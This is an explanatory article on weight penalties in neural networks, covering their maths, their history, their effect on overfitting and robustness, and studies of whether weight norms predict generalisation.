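# Weight penalties in neural networks and their effect on overfitting and robustness

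## What are weight penalties, overfitting and robustness?

A weight penalty is a term added to a neural network's training objective that grows with the size of the network's weights. Engineers use it mainly to limit overfitting, which happens when a network fits chance patterns in its training data, making its error on new data higher than necessary. They also hope that smaller weights make a network more robust, meaning that altered inputs or mistakes in the data affect its answers less. Whether smaller weights do this depends a good deal on the kind of robustness and how it is measured.

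### Weights, loss and overfitting

A neural network turns an input, such as the brightness values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Large networks have billions of weights, and training means searching for good values for them.

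The training loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

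Training error is the network's error on the examples it trained on, and test error is its error on examples kept out of training. Only test error indicates how well the network will do in use, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the true rule is y = x, inputs range from −2 to 2, and the training set has three points, (−1, −1), (0, 0.5) and (1, 1). The middle point is off by 0.5 because of a measurement error. The curve y = 0.5 + x − 0.5x² passes through all three points, so its training error is zero. But it gives 0.5 at x = 2, where the true value is 2, and −3.5 at x = −2, where the true value is −2. The best straight line slightly misses all three training points but is within 0.17 of the true value at both ends. The curve has overfitted, because its x² term, with a weight of −0.5, only helps it fit the measurement error.

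Neural networks run the same risk on a larger scale. Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991), describe it as a mismatch between a very complex network and a training set that contains little information. One remedy is to use fewer weights, as the straight line does. A weight penalty instead keeps all the weights and adds a term to the training loss that grows with their magnitude.

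### The penalised objective and its update rule

The usual form of the objective with an L2 penalty, and the one Krogh and Hertz used, is

loss(w) + (λ/2)||w||²

where w is the list of all the weights, ||w||² is the sum of their squares, and λ is the penalty strength. With λ at zero only the training examples count. As λ grows, a weight has to lower the loss by more to be worth its size.

If the loss in the example above is half the sum of squared errors, the constant term is unpenalised, and λ is 2/3, the best curve becomes y = 0.33 + 0.75x − 0.25x². The penalty halves the unneeded weight on x² and reduces the useful weight on x by a quarter. The curve no longer passes through the training points, but its error drops from 1.5 to 0.17 at x = −2 and from 1.5 to 1.17 at x = 2. The penalty therefore helped, but it also did some harm by moving the weight on x away from its true value of 1. Fleuret,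 in *L2 and L1 penalties*, explains that a penalty generally raises training error and narrows the gap between training error and test error. Training error can't be used to choose λ, because it is always lowest with no penalty. Engineers usually try several values and compare the results on held-out data.

The name "weight decay" comes from what the penalty does to each training step. The gradient of (λ/2)||w||² is simply λw (the ½ is there to cancel the 2 that differentiation produces). A step of gradient descent on the whole objective is then

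w ← w − η(∇loss + λw)

and collecting the terms in w gives

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇loss.

Each step first multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one and then makes the ordinary correction from the data. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.999. A weight of 2 that has no effect on the loss falls to 1.998 after one step and to about 0.74 after a thousand. A weight that does affect the loss settles where the correction from the data offsets the shrinkage, at ∇loss = −λw, so it can stay large only while the data keep pushing it away from zero.

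For plain gradient descent, adding the penalty is equivalent to shrinking the weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* notes that this equivalence does not hold for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight; the AdamW variant applies the shrinkage outside that rescaling.

The idea is older than its use in neural networks. Tikhonov (1963), in *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization*, studied problems whose solution is not unique or changes greatly when the data change slightly, and the L2 penalty is still often named after him. In statistics, Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, studied linear models whose inputs nearly duplicate one another. Ordinary least squares may give two such inputs weights of 100 and −99 where 0.5 and 0.5 would predict almost as well. They added a small constant k to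 the diagonal of the matrix that the solution inverts, as Hoerl had first suggested in 1962. This biases the estimates slightly and makes them much less variable. They proved that some k above zero always brings the estimates closer to the true weights on average, though how large k may be depends on those unknown weights. In 1988 Hanson and Pratt, in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation*, derived weight decay in neural networks from a quadratic cost on the weights; they thought most earlier arguments for it were ad hoc. In 1991 Krogh and Hertz explained mathematically why weight decay improves results on new data, an effect they credited Hinton with reporting in 1987. According to Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, weight decay is now used primarily to keep training stable.

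### L1 against L2, and the trouble with λ

An L1 penalty replaces the sum of squares with the sum of absolute values, λΣ|w|. According to lecture slides from San Diego State University, L2 shrinks a weight in proportion to its size, while L1 pulls it towards zero by a constant amount. Take λ = 0.1 and two weights, 2 and 0.01. The L2 pull, λw, is 0.2 on the large weight and 0.001 on the small one, while the L1 pull is 0.1 on both. L2 therefore keeps shrinking a small weight without quite bringing it to zero, whereas L1 brings it to exactly zero unless the loss on the data offsets the pull. This is why L1 tends to produce sparse networks, in which many connections are absent. The slides add that engineers commonly leave biases out of either penalty, since a bias only shifts a unit's output and penalising it often results in underfitting.

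Hanson and Pratt objected that the quadratic (L2) penalty shrinks large weights at the same proportional rate as small ones, though the large ones may be the useful ones. They experimented with penalties that level off as weights grow, and so mainly shrink weights that are already small. L1 only partly addresses their objection. L2 nevertheless became the default in deep learning, and "weight penalty" without further description nearly always means L2.

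A reported value of λ, the strength of the penalty, means little without the formula and the optimiser used. Krogh and Hertz write the penalty as (λ/2)||w||², while Fleuret and McGill University's course notes, *Regularization*, leave out the ½, so a λ of 0.01 in their notation is the same penalty as 0.02 in Krogh and Hertz's. Saether and colleagues call the strength γ, and Hoerl and Kennard call it k. Hanson and Pratt have no separate λ for the quadratic cost. Their weights shrink by a factor of 1 − 2α at each step, where α is the learning rate, so changing the learning rate also changes the penalty. The effect of λ also depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average over the training examples. With 50,000 examples, the same λ is 50,000 times weaker against a sum than against an average. A given λ also shrinks the weights differently in Adam and in AdamW.

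### Measuring size: the norms

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. Three norms recur in work on robustness, and each gives a different size for the list (3, −4).

- The ℓ1 norm adds the absolute values: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value: 4.

The L1 and L2 penalties apply the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm to the weights. Researchers also use norms to limit how far an attacker may alter an input, and the choice of norm determines which changes are allowed. Two common limits for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 brightness values each, are an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 and an ℓ2 norm of 128/255. The ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. The ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a single value by 128 levels, or all of them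 by about 2 levels each.

Each layer of a neural network has one or more weight matrices, and it is often useful to know how much a matrix can magnify its input. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's ℓ2 length. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5 stretches (1, 0) to length 3 and shrinks (0, 1) to length 0.5, so its spectral norm is 3. If the 0.5 became 2.9, the spectral norm would still be 3, but the sum of squared weights would rise from 9.25 to 17.41. An L2 penalty acts on that sum, so it controls the spectral norm only indirectly.

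### Attacks on the input

An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation chosen to make the network err. If the input is an image, the altered version may look the same as the original to a person. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, describe the standard formulation, in which the attacker may add any perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε and looks for the one that raises the loss the most.

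Finding that worst perturbation exactly is usually too expensive, so researchers approximate it with the same gradients that training uses. In training, the gradient shows how to change the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker holds the weights fixed and asks how to change the input so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Rice and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, does this in a single step. Under an ℓ∞ limit the perturbation is

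δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If the gradient for two pixels is (0.2, −3) and ε is 0.1, it adds 0.1 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is more thorough. It starts from a random perturbation inside the limit, takes a step of size α in the direction of the gradient's signs, and moves any coordinate beyond ±ε back to the boundary. It then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a coordinate that starts at 0.05 moves to 0.09 and then to 0.13, which the projection cuts back to 0.1. The repetition matters because the gradient of a deep network's loss changes as the input moves, so a direction that looked best at the start may be a poor one two steps later.

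Clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network gets wrong. Robust error is the share it gets wrong under a particular attack, which must be stated. An attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, so measured robust error is a lower bound on the worst-case error. Rice and colleagues list a series of published defences that stronger attacks later defeated. Many of these defences had only made the gradients hard for an attacker to use. These failures prompted separate work on certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the limit can change a network's answer.

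Adversarial training is the most direct defence. In place of the ordinary loss it minimises the loss under attack:

minimise over w: Σᵢ max over ||δ|| ≤ ε of loss(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

For each batch of training examples, PGD first searches for perturbations that raise the loss, and gradient descent then updates the weights on the perturbed examples. This search makes training considerably slower. A weight penalty adds almost no computation, which is a large part of its appeal as a possible defence.

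### Three meanings of robustness

Robust error measures a network's robustness to perturbed inputs. The network and its training data are sound, but someone or something alters the input at the time of use. Intuitively, small weights should help. Reed and Marks (1999) observe in *Neural Smithing* that large weights tend to cause sharp transitions in a network's units, so that a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. This observation concerns individual units and does not settle how a network with dozens of layers behaves.

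Robustness to faulty training data means tolerating errors that are present before training begins, such as wrong labels, noisy measurements, or examples planted by an attacker. The mistaken middle point in the three-point example was one such error. Krogh and Hertz studied random errors in the target values, which they described as coming from an unreliable teacher, and found that a penalty of the right size suppresses part of the effect of these errors. This kind of robustness is closely linked to overfitting, since a network that fits wrong labels perfectly has overfitted by definition.

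Another kind of robustness is robustness to a change in the population that the inputs come from. For example, a hospital may train a network on scans from one machine and use it on scans from another, or on patients of a different age. Nobody has tampered with the scans, and the labels may all be correct. The change need not be small in any norm, so a limit of ε on each input does not describe it.

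A network that does well in one of these respects may not do well in the others. For example, a network can tolerate mislabelled training pictures and still fail under a PGD attack, and an adversarially trained network may do badly on the second hospital's scans.

All three matter for safety, because a system in use will meet inputs that differ from its training data. Some differ by accident, as when rain covers a camera lens, and others because somebody who gains from the system's mistake has altered them. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2017 that adversarial examples could work in the physical world, where the camera's viewpoint keeps changing. Rice and colleagues recall that researchers had once believed otherwise. Ordinary test error reveals little about these risks, since engineers measure it on unaltered examples from the same source as the training set. A weight penalty may lower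 test error and still leave the system as easy to attack as before.

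## Why do smaller weights reduce overfitting?

A weight penalty shrinks useful weights along with useless ones, so it isn't obvious that the penalty should lower the error on new data. In linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, one can calculate exactly what the penalty does. Most explanations for neural networks start from that case and argue that something similar happens in a deep network, though this is harder to show.

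### How far each weight shrinks

Take n training examples with inputs x and targets y, and let the loss be half the average squared error. With an L2 penalty the objective is

(1/2n) Σ(w·x − y)² + (λ/2)||w||²

and its gradient is zero at

w = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X is the table of inputs with one row per example and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, with nλ as the constant k that Hoerl and Kennard added to the diagonal.

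The formula is easier to understand one direction at a time. A direction here is a weighted combination of the inputs, such as the average brightness of a picture or the difference between its left and right halves. Every training set has a set of perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated (the eigenvectors of XᵀX), and the objective splits into a separate small problem for each. Suppose the inputs have mean zero. Let h be their variance along one of these directions, and let ŵ be the weight that fits the training data best without a penalty. Moving the weight from ŵ to w raises the loss by (h/2)(w − ŵ)², so what remains is to minimise

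(h/2)(w − ŵ)² + (λ/2)w².

The derivative, h(w − ŵ) + λw, is zero at

w = h/(h + λ) · ŵ.

The penalty therefore multiplies each weight by h/(h + λ). This factor is close to one in directions where the inputs vary a lot compared with λ, and close to zero where they hardly vary. Where the inputs hardly vary, a large change in the weight barely alters the training loss, so even a small penalty shrinks the weight a lot.

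The same factor explains the three-point example in the introduction. The loss there was half the sum of squared errors, so the factor uses sums of squares instead of variances. The sum is 2 for x and 2/3 for x², which is measured from its mean because the constant term is not penalized. With λ = 2/3, the factors are 3/4 and 1/2, so the penalty reduced the weight on x by a quarter and the weight on x² by half.

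The sum of the factors over all directions, Σ h/(h + λ), is the number of effective degrees of freedom. A linear model with 100 weights has 100 effective degrees of freedom when λ is zero and the inputs vary in every direction. A penalty makes the model simpler by lowering this number without removing any weights. A direction with h equal to λ counts as half a weight, and one with h a hundredth of λ counts as about a hundredth of a weight.

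### A worked example

Suppose a model's inputs vary along two directions. They vary widely along the first (h = 10), where the true weight is 1, and narrowly along the second (h = 0.1), where the true weight is 0. The targets contain random noise of variance σ², with σ²/n = 0.5.

The excess error is the expected squared error on new examples beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. If new inputs vary as the training inputs did, a direction with true weight w* contributes

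hλ²w*²/(h + λ)² + (σ²/n) · h²/(h + λ)².

The first term comes from bias, because the penalty pulls the weight towards zero by the fraction λ/(h + λ) for every training set. The second term is variance, the error that arises because the noise, and therefore the weight, differs between training sets. Raising λ increases the first term and reduces the second.

| λ | Factor, wide direction | Factor, narrow direction | Effective degrees of freedom | Error from bias | Error from variance | Excess error |
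|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2.50 | 0.13 | 2.6 |

With no penalty, each direction contributes 0.5 to the excess error, even though the narrow one is unrelated to the target. At λ = 1, the narrow direction's contribution drops to 0.004, while the useful weight shrinks by only 9%. At λ = 10, the useful weight shrinks by half, and the resulting bias adds far more error than the noise did. An enormous penalty would set both weights to zero and give the worst model here, with an excess error of 10. The moderate penalty helps because it shrinks the narrow direction's weight much more than the useful one.

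The best value of λ in this example is about 0.65, which gives an excess error of 0.49. Calculating it requires knowing the true weights and the noise, which nobody knows in practice, so engineers estimate the error on held-out data. Held-out error is the excess error plus a constant for the noise, so a large enough held-out set will put the candidate values of λ in the right order. Trying λ = 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 would give excess errors of 1.0, 0.62, 0.50 and 2.6, so they would choose λ = 1. A coarse search like this is usually good enough because the error changes little near its minimum.

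### Weights the data leave free, and noisy targets

Krogh and Hertz proved two results about linear networks, and both follow from the shrinkage factor. One concerns directions in which the training inputs do not vary, which always exist when there are fewer examples than weights. For example, a pixel may be black, with value zero, in every training picture. Its weight never affects the loss, so gradient descent without a penalty leaves it at its random starting value, which adds an error when the pixel is not black in a new picture. Because h = 0 in this direction, the factor is zero for any positive λ, and even a tiny penalty eventually shrinks the weight to zero. Among all the solutions that fit the training data equally well, such a penalty selects the one with the smallest norm, which Krogh and Hertz note is the best on average.

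The other result is about noise in the targets. For each direction, they found the λ that minimises the expected error. In the notation used here it is σ²/(n w*²), which does not depend on h. (They write σ²/u², because their loss is a sum over the examples and u is their symbol for the true weight.) The best penalty is therefore stronger when the targets are noisier and weaker when the true weights are larger. Since the true weights are unknown, they also averaged over random ones, which replaces w*² by the mean squared true weight. In the worked example that mean is 0.5, so the formula gives λ = 1, close to the best value.

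Krogh and Hertz assumed that new inputs vary equally in all directions, including those in which the training inputs barely varied. This assumption makes the penalty's benefit much larger, because errors in the example's poorly determined weight then count as much as errors in its other weight. If both directions had variance 1 in new data, the excess error would be 5.05 without a penalty and 0.09 with λ = 1.

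For networks with hidden layers, their argument holds only near a set of weights that fits the training data. There, the network's output is roughly linear in small changes to the weights, so the same reasoning applies as long as the errors in the targets are small. They admit that the smallest-norm solution cannot be proven best in general, and appeal to Ockham's razor instead.

Krogh and Hertz then trained networks on NetTalk, a task in which a network reads English text and chooses the phoneme for each letter. The network had about 8,400 weights. They trained it on between 400 and 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. After 300 epochs, the squared error on the test words was clearly lower with weight decay (λ = 0.00008) than without. The share of wrong phonemes also fell, though by less. Values of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave nearly the same curves. The experiment covered only one architecture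 on one task, and the network was small by today's standards, but it showed the effect in a nonlinear network.

Theory for deeper networks is less developed. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent with Weight Decay*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) study a broad family of deep networks trained on squared error with an L2 penalty. They split the error on new data into three parts, due to the data, imperfect training, and how much the learned function oscillates around the training inputs. Under their conditions, gradient descent comes close to the lowest possible training loss, and the oscillation can then decline if training stays near that loss long enough. The conditions are fairly demanding. For example, one layer must have more weights than the total number of values in the training targets.

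### The penalty as a prior belief

Statisticians also read the L2 penalty as a belief about the weights held before seeing any data. Suppose each weight comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance s², and the noise in the targets is Gaussian with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights given the training data are those that minimise

Σ(w·x − y)²/(2σ²) + ||w||²/(2s²).

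Multiplying by σ²/n turns this into the penalised objective above, with λ = σ²/(ns²). This λ equals Krogh and Hertz's averaged optimum, with s² as the mean squared true weight. If the loss is an average over examples, doubling the number of examples therefore halves the right λ. An L1 penalty corresponds in the same way to a distribution with a sharp peak at zero.

This interpretation appeared early in neural network research. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, treated their complexity penalty as an assumption about the prior distribution of the weights, and used it to predict sunspots and currency exchange rates. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, derived the L2 penalty from the length of a message that conveys the training targets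 by transmitting the network's weights and then its remaining errors. If both have Gaussian codes of fixed width, the length grows with the sum of squared errors plus a constant times the sum of squared weights, so minimising the penalised error also minimises the message length.

The prior is reasonable in a regression whose inputs have comparable scales. It is harder to defend in a deep network, where few people have any belief about an individual weight, let alone the same belief about every weight.

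### Stopping early instead

Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops before it has converged does nearly the same thing as an L2 penalty. Along a direction with variance h, the distance between the weight and ŵ shrinks at a rate proportional to h. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, and the steps are small, the weight at time t is

w(t) = (1 − e^(−ht)) ŵ.

Training fits the weights quickly in directions with large variance and slowly in directions with small variance, so stopping early leaves the poorly determined weights close to zero. Early stopping at time t is comparable to a weight penalty with λ = 1/t. In the worked example, stopping at t = 1 gives factors of 0.99995 for the large-variance direction and 0.095 for the small-variance one, while the penalty with λ = 1 gives 0.91 and 0.09. The excess error is 0.50 with both methods.

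Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, showed that early stopping closely matches ridge regression in general. If training stops at time t, the expected squared distance from the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t.

Whether early stopping or ridge regression is better depends on the standard of comparison. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved that when the target is a linear function plus noise, the excess error of early-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. On some problems ridge regression is much worse even with the best λ, and the gap widens as the sample grows. This may be because, in a well-determined direction, the penalty leaves a bias of 1/(1 + ht), which falls slowly as t grows, while early stopping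 leaves e^(−ht), which falls very fast. But *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) studies a setting where ridge regression with the right λ is provably optimal. In that setting, gradient descent on the penalised objective can come close to the optimum, but gradient descent on the unpenalised objective cannot, even when stopped at the best time. The two results are compatible because a method can stay within a constant factor of the optimum without reaching it.

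Combining early stopping with a weight penalty helps less than one might hope. In simulations with 40 examples and 100 weights, *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) finds that when the penalty is too weak, stopping at the right moment gives about the same error as training to the end with the best penalty. When the penalty is too strong, early stopping helps little.

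Part of this carries over to non-linear models. Wu and colleagues cite a result of theirs for smooth convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one. The weights along the gradient descent path and those produced by L2 penalties of different strengths differ in norm by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. This guarantee doesn't cover deep networks, because their losses aren't convex. In the NetTalk experiment, Krogh and Hertz also recorded the lowest test error reached at any time during training, which is the best early stopping could have achieved. This error was still lower with weight decay than without.

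Rögnvaldsson (1998), in *A simple trick for estimating the weight decay parameter*, used the connection between early stopping and weight decay to reduce the search for λ. His method trains once without a penalty, stops early, and divides the length of the loss gradient at that point by twice the length of the weight vector. For a penalty written λ||w||², that ratio is the value of λ at which the penalty's gradient would be as large as the loss gradient at those weights. He offers it only as a rough estimate.

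### Weight size as a measure of capacity

Another argument is based on how many patterns a network could fit if the labels were random. A network that can fit any labels has a low training error whether or not it has learned anything. The classical measure of this ability is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which the network can assign every possible combination of two labels. Networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights, although the known bounds on the VC dimension suggest that they need more, because these bounds grow at least in proportion to the number of weights.

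Peter Bartlett offered an explanation in *For valid generalization* (1996), where he argued that how large the weights are matters more than how many there are. His networks have one output, whose sign is the predicted label. He counted a training example as properly fitted only if the output had the right sign and was at least some distance γ from zero. A network with small weights can't change its output by that much between neighbouring inputs, however many units it has, so it can fit fewer combinations of labels in this stricter sense.

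The journal version, Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, gives the result for a network with two layers of sigmoid units (units whose output levels off at both ends). If the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most A, there are n inputs and m training examples, then the probability of error on a new example is at most

an error estimate from the training set + A³√((log n)/m),

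leaving out some logarithmic factors. The number of hidden units does not appear. Bartlett concluded that the result supports weight decay and early stopping, since both keep weights small while the training error falls.

The formula is of little use for predicting actual error. With 3,072 inputs, 50,000 examples and A = 2, the second term is about 0.1. With A = 5 it is about 1.6, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A unit with 3,072 inputs and weights of only 0.01 already has A of about 31. The problem gets worse with depth, because the exponent of A in Bartlett's general bound is ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2 for a network with ℓ layers, which is 3 for two layers and 55 for ten. The bound also depends on the sum of absolute weights into each unit, which an L2 penalty controls only loosely.

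ReLU units, which are common today, output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so Bartlett's intuition that small weights keep a sigmoid unit in the nearly straight part of its curve does not apply to them. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network without biases multiplies all its scores by the same number and changes none of its answers. Later bounds therefore compare the size of the weights with the margin, the lead of the correct class's score over the next highest. The best known of these, published by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky in 2017, uses the product of the layers' spectral norms, which limits how much the whole network can stretch a change in its input. Another measure of the weights' size is the path norm, which multiplies the sizes of the weights along every route from input to output and adds up the products. Doubling one layer's weights and halving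 the next layer's changes neither the path norm nor the function that a ReLU network without biases computes.

### Do weight norms predict error on new data?

If weight size determines how much a network overfits, then among networks that fit their training data equally well, those with smaller norms should do better on new data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this on a large scale in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same low training loss, using every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including learning rate, batch size, depth and λ. Repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They checked whether each of some 40 measures ranked the networks in the same order as the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error.

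The score is Kendall's rank correlation. It is 1 if a higher value of the measure always goes with a larger gap, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if a higher value always goes with a smaller gap. Jiang and colleagues computed it over all the networks together and also within groups that differed in a single setting, since a measure may score well overall only because it varies with a setting such as depth.

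| Measure | All networks | Only λ differs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | 0 |
| L2 norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.124 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.073 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.338 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.741 |
| λ itself (higher λ, smaller gap) | – | 0.735 |

Bartlett was right that the number of weights is a poor guide. Larger networks had slightly smaller gaps, a pattern related to double descent, in which test error falls again as networks grow very large. But the plain norm of the weights did little better than chance, and the spectral bound ranked the networks largely backwards. The bound did worst when networks differed in depth, where its correlation with the gap was −0.908. It multiplies in another factor for every layer, yet the deeper networks in this study generalised better. Norms were also misleading for dropout, which switches off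 random units during training. More dropout usually means a smaller gap, but here it went with larger norms.

The last column is the most relevant to weight penalties. Raising λ within the tested range reduced the gap, and a correlation of 0.735 means that about 87 of every 100 pairs came out in the expected order. Ranking the same networks by the norm of their weights put only about 56 of 100 pairs in the right order. If the penalty worked simply by making the whole weight vector shorter, the two numbers should be much closer. However, all the networks had normalisation layers, which Jiang and colleagues folded into the neighbouring weights before measuring, so the norm they measured isn't quite the quantity the penalty acted on.

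The best-performing measures were based on sharpness, which is how easily a small change to the trained weights raises the training loss. The one in the table is the smallest change, relative to the size of each weight, that brings the training error to 10%. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021) also found that Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared weights) and spectral norms consistently underperformed other measures and varied more in performance across datasets.

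More recent work has strengthened the case against norms. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on small pictures of clothing and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate. Test error hardly changed. With gradient descent, the path norm, which was the best of the norms in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, began near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. With Adam at a tenth of that rate, it was above 100,000 again. When they corrupted a growing share of the training labels, the same tenfold change in learning rate determined whether the path norm rose or fell.

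In many modern networks, normalisation layers cancel the overall scale of the weights that come before them. Zhang and Louis also prove that, for such a network, a run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay has an exact counterpart with an exponentially growing learning rate and a changing weight decay. The two runs compute the same function at every step, so they have the same test error, but the weights in the second can be larger by orders of magnitude. A norm that depends on this scale therefore can't explain how well the network generalises.

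Zhang and Louis accept the objection that a good measure should react to the choice of optimiser, since optimisers influence what a network learns, but only if the predictions change too. They criticise measures that change by a factor of a million when the predictions hardly change. This criticism doesn't rule out a better norm. It also doesn't count against training with weight penalties, which improved generalisation in Jiang and colleagues' own experiments.

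The linear example helps explain this combination. The penalty helped there because it shrank the poorly determined weight by 91% and the useful one by only 9%, but the norm, a single number for the length of the weight vector, does not show which weights shrank. Researchers can still work out how the norm and the error are related in models simple enough to solve. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (2025) does this for linear models and for random-features models, in which only the last layer learns. Nobody has a comparably exact account for deep networks whose layers all learn.

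Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) repeated the ranking exercise in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, using test pictures that had been blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded. A measure that ranked networks well on clean pictures did not reliably do so on degraded ones. Sharpness and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input were among the best single predictors. The size of this gradient measures how strongly the network reacts to small changes in a picture. The quantity being predicted was again a gap, this time between training accuracy and accuracy on the degraded pictures. Nakai and colleagues point out that a network can have a small gap simply because it is inaccurate on both.

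## Do large networks need a weight penalty to generalise?

An image network can easily have thirty times as many weights as training examples. Linear theory suggests that something must constrain the extra weights, and researchers long thought that penalties and similar techniques did much of this. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training networks without those techniques.

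### Fitting random labels

Zhang et al. (2017) tested how much a network can memorise. They gave each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a random label and trained several networks on them with the usual settings. The labels now had nothing to do with the pictures, so a network could fit them only by memorising each one. All the networks fitted more than 99% of the random labels, and most fitted every one. Test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. Training took only a few times longer than with the correct labels. The networks also fitted the training set when random noise replaced the pictures.

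Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can memorise any chosen outputs for n different examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.65 million in their version of Inception, an image network from Google. The proof projects the examples onto a line, so that each becomes a single number, and gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of these numbers. The lowest example then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so one can choose the output weights in order, using each to correct the output for one more example.

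Suppose the three inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If all three targets are 1, the output weights are 2, −4 and 4, and their squares sum to 36. If the targets are 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 2, −6 and 10, and their squares sum to 140. The irregular targets need larger weights in this example, which is a reason to expect a weight penalty to discourage memorisation.

In practice, the usual weight penalties did little to stop networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay, Inception and the plain fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, and only AlexNet, an older image network, failed to. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, Inception fitted 95% of random labels without weight decay and 88% with it.

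### Switching off weight decay

The other half of the experiment used the correct labels and compared test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay.

| Network | Random cropping | With weight decay | Without | Gain from decay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | yes | 89.05% | 89.31% | −0.26 |
| Inception | no | 86.03% | 85.75% | 0.28 |
| Inception without normalisation layers | no | 83.00% | 82.00% | 1.00 |
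| AlexNet | yes | 81.22% | 79.66% | 1.56 |
| AlexNet | no | 77.36% | 76.07% | 1.29 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | no | 53.35% | 52.39% | 0.96 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | no | 50.39% | 50.51% | −0.12 |

Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points mean little, because with 10,000 test pictures, chance alone moves an accuracy near 89% by about 0.3 points. The larger gains are more believable but still small compared with the three to four points added by random cropping, which trains the network on a different cut-out of each picture every time.

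Weight decay mattered more on ImageNet. Inception reached a test accuracy of 59.80% without weight decay, dropout or altered copies of the training images. Adding weight decay alone raised this to 67.18%, which removed almost a fifth of the errors. Early stopping would not have replaced weight decay, because the best accuracy at any point in training was 63.16% without it and 72.57% with it. Altered copies alone did better than weight decay alone, reaching 72.95%, and all three together reached 77.84%.

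Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation, which includes weight decay, is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good results on new data. A network trained without any explicit regularisation reached 59.80% accuracy on a task where guessing gets 0.1%, and a network trained with weight decay can still memorise random labels. So weight decay can't be the main reason these networks generalise.

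The ImageNet result shows that weight decay can still help. The experiment compared only one penalty with none, so it does not show how well each network would have done with its best λ. Zhang and colleagues describe weight decay as a tuning parameter that often improves the final test error. They also say that it sometimes helps a network fit its training data, which suggests that it also affects the course of training.

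*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) reports that test error kept falling as networks grew past the size needed to fit the training set, with no weight penalty and even with 5% of the labels randomised. The best weight decay setting lowered test error only slightly further.

### What restrains a network without a penalty?

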